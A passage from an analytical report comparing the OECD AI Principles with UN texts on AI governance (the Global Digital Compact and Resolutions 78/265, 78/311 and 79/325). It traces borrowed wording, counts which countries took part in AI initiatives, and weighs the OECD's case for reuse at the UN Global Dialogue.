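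The co-facilitators of the Global Digital Compact also took wording on AI from General Assembly resolutions. Their June revision used Resolution 78/265's clause on AI systems that "advance, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity", for which the OECD has no equivalent. They added the eleven lifecycle stages in the July revision, ten days after the Assembly had repeated them in the Chinese-led resolution. They circulated that revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), and the talks continued. The Compact that member states adopted in September still includes the lifecycle list.

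In the Compact, states agree to support "interoperability and compatibility" between their approaches to governing AI. The OECD Council added a similar provision to its Recommendation on 3 May 2024, too late to be the source of the idea. The General Assembly had asked for "internationally interoperable safeguards, practices and standards" in March, and the Compact's zero draft of 1 April already called for interoperability between AI governance frameworks. Many of the same governments sat in all these forums, and the idea was probably spreading through several of them at once.

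### Transparency and human oversight

The UN's provision on transparency is closer to the OECD Principles in aim than in wording. Under the 2019 text, a bank's customer should be able to challenge a loan refusal based on an AI system's output. In clause 6(k) of Resolution 78/265, the General Assembly encouraged "notice and explanation" for people affected by such decisions. It also suggested human review, "human decision-making alternatives" or redress for those harmed by them. The clause goes further than the OECD text on human review. Its vocabulary comes from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which has one principle called "Notice and Explanation" and another whose title begins "Human Alternatives".

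Little of this reached the Compact. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators wanted AI systems to be "reliable, explainable and inclusive", three adjectives from Resolution 78/265, but they dropped "explainable" in May. In the adopted text, states undertake to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems". The bank's customer could not tell from this what information to expect, or whether the bank must provide any. Transparency and accountability are both headings in the OECD AI Principles, but the words are so common that they are weak evidence of borrowing.

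The phrase "human oversight" is distinctive enough to trace, and it points to a source other than the OECD. In 2019 the OECD wrote of a "capacity for human determination", while the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, published the same year, used "human agency and oversight". UNESCO combined the two in 2021 under the heading "Human oversight and determination", where "determination" is probably another small borrowing from the OECD. The Assembly kept only "human oversight" in March 2024, and the co-facilitators put "effective human oversight" into the Compact that May. By then, in its revision of 3 May 2024, the OECD had replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the phrase the Commission's experts had used in 2019.

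## The objection that most countries were left out, and the UN bodies of 2025 and 2026

Most of the governments that negotiated the UN texts of 2024 had no part in writing the OECD AI Principles. The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI made this kind of exclusion one of its main complaints about AI governance in general. It wrote in its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that "whole parts of the world have been left out" of international discussions on governing AI. The body's 39 members, from 33 countries by the OECD's count, served in a personal capacity.

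The objection that most countries were left out was based on fairness and effectiveness. People affected by a technology should have a meaningful role in decisions about it. Rules that cover only some countries will also work badly, because AI systems cross borders and a country outside the rules can compete by offering weaker protection. The second reason should concern wealthy countries as much as poor ones.

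The habit of reusing agreed language makes the objection more serious. A government that joins late has to argue against wording that others already treat as normal, even if nobody meant to exclude it. This remains a risk at the UN, but it has mostly not happened there so far, because the 2024 texts took little wording from the OECD.

### The count of seven initiatives

To measure the problem, the advisory body counted which countries were party to seven initiatives from outside the UN:

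- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023), from the first AI Safety Summit
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), from the following summit

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none. Of the 68 countries in between, 44 were party to only one or two. The 118 were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

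| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The figure of seven countries partly reflects which initiatives were sampled. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, which has only seven member countries, so no other country was likely to be party to every initiative. Without that statement, the list would probably have been longer.

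The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what the advisory body left out. The body excluded the UNESCO Recommendation and the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024, all of which developing countries had helped to negotiate. It also excluded regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was. These choices are reasonable for measuring the reach of initiatives outside the UN, but they mean the figure does not show that 118 countries had no say in any international text on AI.

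The count also does not measure who wrote the texts, because the advisory body generally treated a country as a party if it had endorsed the document. Egypt, which joined the OECD Recommendation after 2019, would qualify although it was not an original signatory. More than 118 countries were outside the OECD text alone. It had 46 Adherents at the end of 2023, which left out 147 of the UN's 193 members. The body also counted countries rather than people, and the 118 do not include China or India because both had supported the G20 AI Principles. The figures also do not distinguish countries that declined to take part from those that were not invited.

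### Drafting, joining and development

The general objection combines complaints about who drafted the principles, who may join them, and whether they neglect development. The OECD can answer some of these complaints much better than others.

The critics are right about the facts of the drafting. No African government was among the 42 signatories of 2019, and five of the six non-members that signed were Latin American. In its background note to the Recommendation, the OECD calls the process "inclusive and participatory", but supports this by citing the range of professions and sectors in its expert group. Such a group can still represent few of the world's governments.

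The complaint about joining is weaker, since the OECD Council has invited non-members to adhere from the start. The Council also invites them to "take due account" of the Recommendation, so a government can use the text without adhering to it.

The complaint about development is partly justified. The principles call for less inequality and a fair spread of AI's benefits, and one provision includes developing countries in international co-operation. But much of the advice to governments assumes that they have money to spend. According to the summary of the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country. A government without such resources gains little from advice to "consider long-term public investment" in AI research. The OECD Council recommended sharing AI knowledge "as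 appropriate", but it did not ask wealthy governments to pay for computing power or training elsewhere. *Governing AI for Humanity* proposed a global fund for AI and a network of centres to provide expertise, computing power and data.

The OECD has largely accepted this division of labour. In comments on the advisory body's interim report, the OECD (2024) credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity-building and described its own main function as expert analysis and the exchange of good practice. It said wider access to the benefits of AI fit the UN's mandate well, and acknowledged that its own work on AI in particular sectors did not focus specifically on the UN's development goals. If the work is divided this way, the neglect of development is a reason for the UN to add its own provisions, as it did in Resolution 78/311, but only a weak reason to reject what the OECD wrote about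 transparency or safety.

### Who has joined

By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight non-members had adhered, according to the OECD's five-year review. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025.

| Adherents | Countries |
|---|---|
| OECD members in the European Union (22) | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovak Republic, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
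| Other European OECD members and Türkiye (5) | Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
| OECD members in the Americas (6) | Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, United States |
| OECD members in Asia, the Pacific and the Middle East (5) | Australia, Israel, Japan, Korea, New Zealand |
| Non-members that signed in May 2019 (4) | Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Romania |
| Non-members that joined between 2019 and 2023 (4) | Egypt, Malta, Singapore, Ukraine |
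| Non-member that joined in 2025 (1) | Saudi Arabia |

Colombia and Costa Rica also signed in 2019 as non-members but have since joined the OECD. The table adds up to 47 countries, the same total as on the OECD's overview page. The Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted ten non-members rather than nine, so there may be one more.

The invitation to join has therefore added few countries. On this list, the Recommendation gained five Adherents between 2019 and 2025, and Egypt is the only African one. Some governments may see no benefit in adhering to a text they can already use freely, while others may object to its origin or lack the staff to deal with it. Any of these reasons could explain the low number, so it does not prove that most countries reject the principles.

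The G20 widened support further in June 2019, when China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, which have not adhered, supported the same five principles. With the 47 Adherents, they make 52 governments, or just over a quarter of the UN's membership. The G20 added far more in population and economic weight than in number of countries. It is also a selective group, so its support does little for the small and poor countries that make up most of the 118.

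### The Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's most substantial reply is to offer non-members a role in its continuing work. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative, began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi chaired by India, it merged with the OECD's work on AI. The OECD reports that the merged partnership started with 44 member countries, including India, Senegal and Serbia, and that Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

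The members take part "on equal footing", according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Their main working body, the Plenary, meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy reports and decide on new members. Members such as India and Senegal can therefore help choose what the partnership studies and what advice it publishes.

A country that wants to join now must:

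- adhere to the OECD Recommendation
- demonstrate an active role in promoting responsible AI, grounded in human rights
- be able to nominate experts with enough knowledge of AI
- pay €20,000 a year
- obtain the consensus of the existing members

The fee is small for a national government. The requirement for experts is probably harder to meet for a country with few AI researchers, and the consensus rule allows any member to block an application. The adherence rule matters most for the dispute about authorship, because a new applicant must commit to the Recommendation before it can take part as an equal. India, Senegal and Serbia were members of the merged partnership from the start, and none was an Adherent in December 2023. The adherence rule applies to countries "seeking to join", so these three seem to have remained members without meeting it.

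GPAI membership also does not guarantee wider representation. Senegal is the partnership's only African member country. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine adhere to the Recommendation but do not belong to GPAI.

### Does a right to join answer the complaint?

An invitation to join answers the charge that the OECD runs a closed club, but it does not give newcomers the bargaining power that the original signatories had. For example, a government that wants the principles to include a duty to support languages with little training data can adhere to the Recommendation without that duty or stay outside. It cannot make its signature conditional on the change, as an original signatory could have in 2019.

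Adhering gives a country only limited influence over later versions. On its overview page, the OECD writes that "Adherents updated" the principles in 2024, but in the legal text it attributes the revision to the OECD Council, where only OECD members vote. An Adherent such as Egypt could give its views in the survey that preceded the revision but could not vote on the result. India's equal status in GPAI presumably gives it no vote either, because that status covers the partnership's projects and not the wording of the Recommendation.

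This objection has good replies. Countries often join agreements that others negotiated, and a late joiner at least knows what it is accepting. The Recommendation is not binding, so an imperfect clause does little harm. The content also seems acceptable to many governments that did not write it. China, India, Indonesia and South Africa supported the principles within weeks, and UNESCO's much larger membership agreed to similar ideas on transparency and human control in 2021.

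These replies support using the OECD text as a source of ideas. They are less convincing as a defence of using it as a baseline text at the UN, the document negotiators start from and measure changes against. In that case, 146 governments that have not adhered to it would have to argue for every change to wording they did not negotiate. Negotiating a phrase afresh at the UN largely avoids this problem, because each of those governments can object before the phrase becomes agreed language.

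The OECD has recognised that its standards affect non-member countries. In an update on all its standard-setting, the OECD (2025) reported that its staff were developing a way to screen new and revised Recommendations for their main effects on countries, including non-members. This screening could reveal a harmful clause before the Council adopts it, but it would not give the affected countries a vote. The OECD did not present it as a response to complaints about AI.

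### Resolution 79/325

The Compact promised two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. This time all UN members could negotiate from the beginning. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* starts with an informal consultation in January 2025. A zero draft followed on 19 March, and member states held five readings of it by 12 May. It then went through four revisions, the last on 17 July. Organisations outside government could submit comments for three weeks in February and attend two sessions, but the readings were for member states.

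The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel consists of 40 experts who assess the effects of AI on society and provide scientific advice for international discussions. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others exchange experience and discuss co-operation. The Assembly gave it seven themes:

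- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability between approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- openly available software, data and AI models

The list gives capacity-building and linguistic implications more prominence than the OECD's ten provisions do. It also continues the UN's practice of drawing on its own earlier texts. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the title of Resolution 78/265, and the Compact had already combined transparency, accountability and human oversight.

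The advisory body recommended that the scientific panel co-operate with research efforts at the OECD and GPAI, and it proposed the dialogue as a place for governments that do not usually agree to exchange views. It objected to the limited membership of existing initiatives but did not dismiss their work.

Governments have different reasons to prefer one forum or the other. China is neither an Adherent nor a member of GPAI, so it has no vote on the OECD's text, but it led the negotiation of Resolution 78/311 at the UN. The European Union takes part in the OECD's work and in GPAI, and its AI Act uses the OECD's definition. The United States belongs to both the OECD and GPAI. Its reported opposition to new AI oversight bodies during its G20 presidency suggests that it prefers the existing principles to new institutions, although the UN panel and Dialogue are only advisory.

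### The OECD's case for building on existing work

The OECD has tried to influence the UN process through written submissions. Its comments of March 2024 came from its staff and its Working Party on AI Governance, which discussed them at two meetings. The OECD suggested that the advisory body define "AI" more precisely and consider using the OECD's explanation of its own definition. It also proposed extending its database of AI policies to UN members not yet included, possibly under joint branding, and offered the UN a seat in its expert group on future risks. It wrote that efforts to involve countries beyond its members and partners were under way and could be strengthened with the UN's help.

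In its next submission, which it dates to 30 April 2026, the OECD (2026) asked the Global Dialogue to avoid duplicating other initiatives and to draw on "internationally agreed references". As examples, it gave its own definition of an AI system, description of the AI lifecycle and framework for reporting AI incidents. It argued that the Dialogue's value lay in bringing existing discussions to "a wider global audience".

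There is a practical argument for reusing the OECD's work. The OECD pointed out that different definitions and reporting rules raise costs for companies that operate in several countries and can slow the spread of useful systems, especially among small firms. A government with three officials working on AI may well prefer a ready-made definition to a year of talks about a new one. The OECD also has resources that would be expensive to duplicate, including a database of more than 2,200 policy initiatives.

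But under the proposal, most countries would receive work that others have done, which is close to what the critics complain about. "Internationally agreed" also overstates the definition's support, since 47 governments have adhered to it and the G20 never included it in its annex. The OECD's overview page similarly overstates adoption by listing the United Nations among the bodies that use the OECD's definition of an AI system and its lifecycle. The advisory body did cite the definition, but the General Assembly used neither in Resolution 78/265.

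The OECD acknowledged in the same submission that many countries and regions were underrepresented in discussions on AI governance, and that taking part meaningfully requires capacity and knowledge as well as an invitation. This applies to the UN too, because a right to attend five readings of a draft means little to a government with nobody to send. The OECD's own remedy is an AI policy toolkit, which it developed through workshops with countries in Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. One purpose of the toolkit is to help governments assess how closely they follow the OECD AI Principles, which were already fixed when those countries helped to shape the guidance.

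The submission also shows wording moving the other way, towards the OECD. The OECD described "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" as central to its principles, although that phrase is not in the Recommendation. It also matched its provisions on transparency, accountability and human oversight to the UN's theme of the same name. When the OECD (2026) posted the submission on its website in June, it added that the views were the authors' own and not necessarily those of the organisation or its member countries. The submission is therefore weak evidence of what OECD governments want from the Dialogue.

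The Dialogue's first session was scheduled for July 2026, and the scientific panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. The OECD's guide to its contributions in that report lists an index of AI indicators, a monitor of AI incidents, the policy observatory that houses its database, and GPAI, but not the AI Principles.
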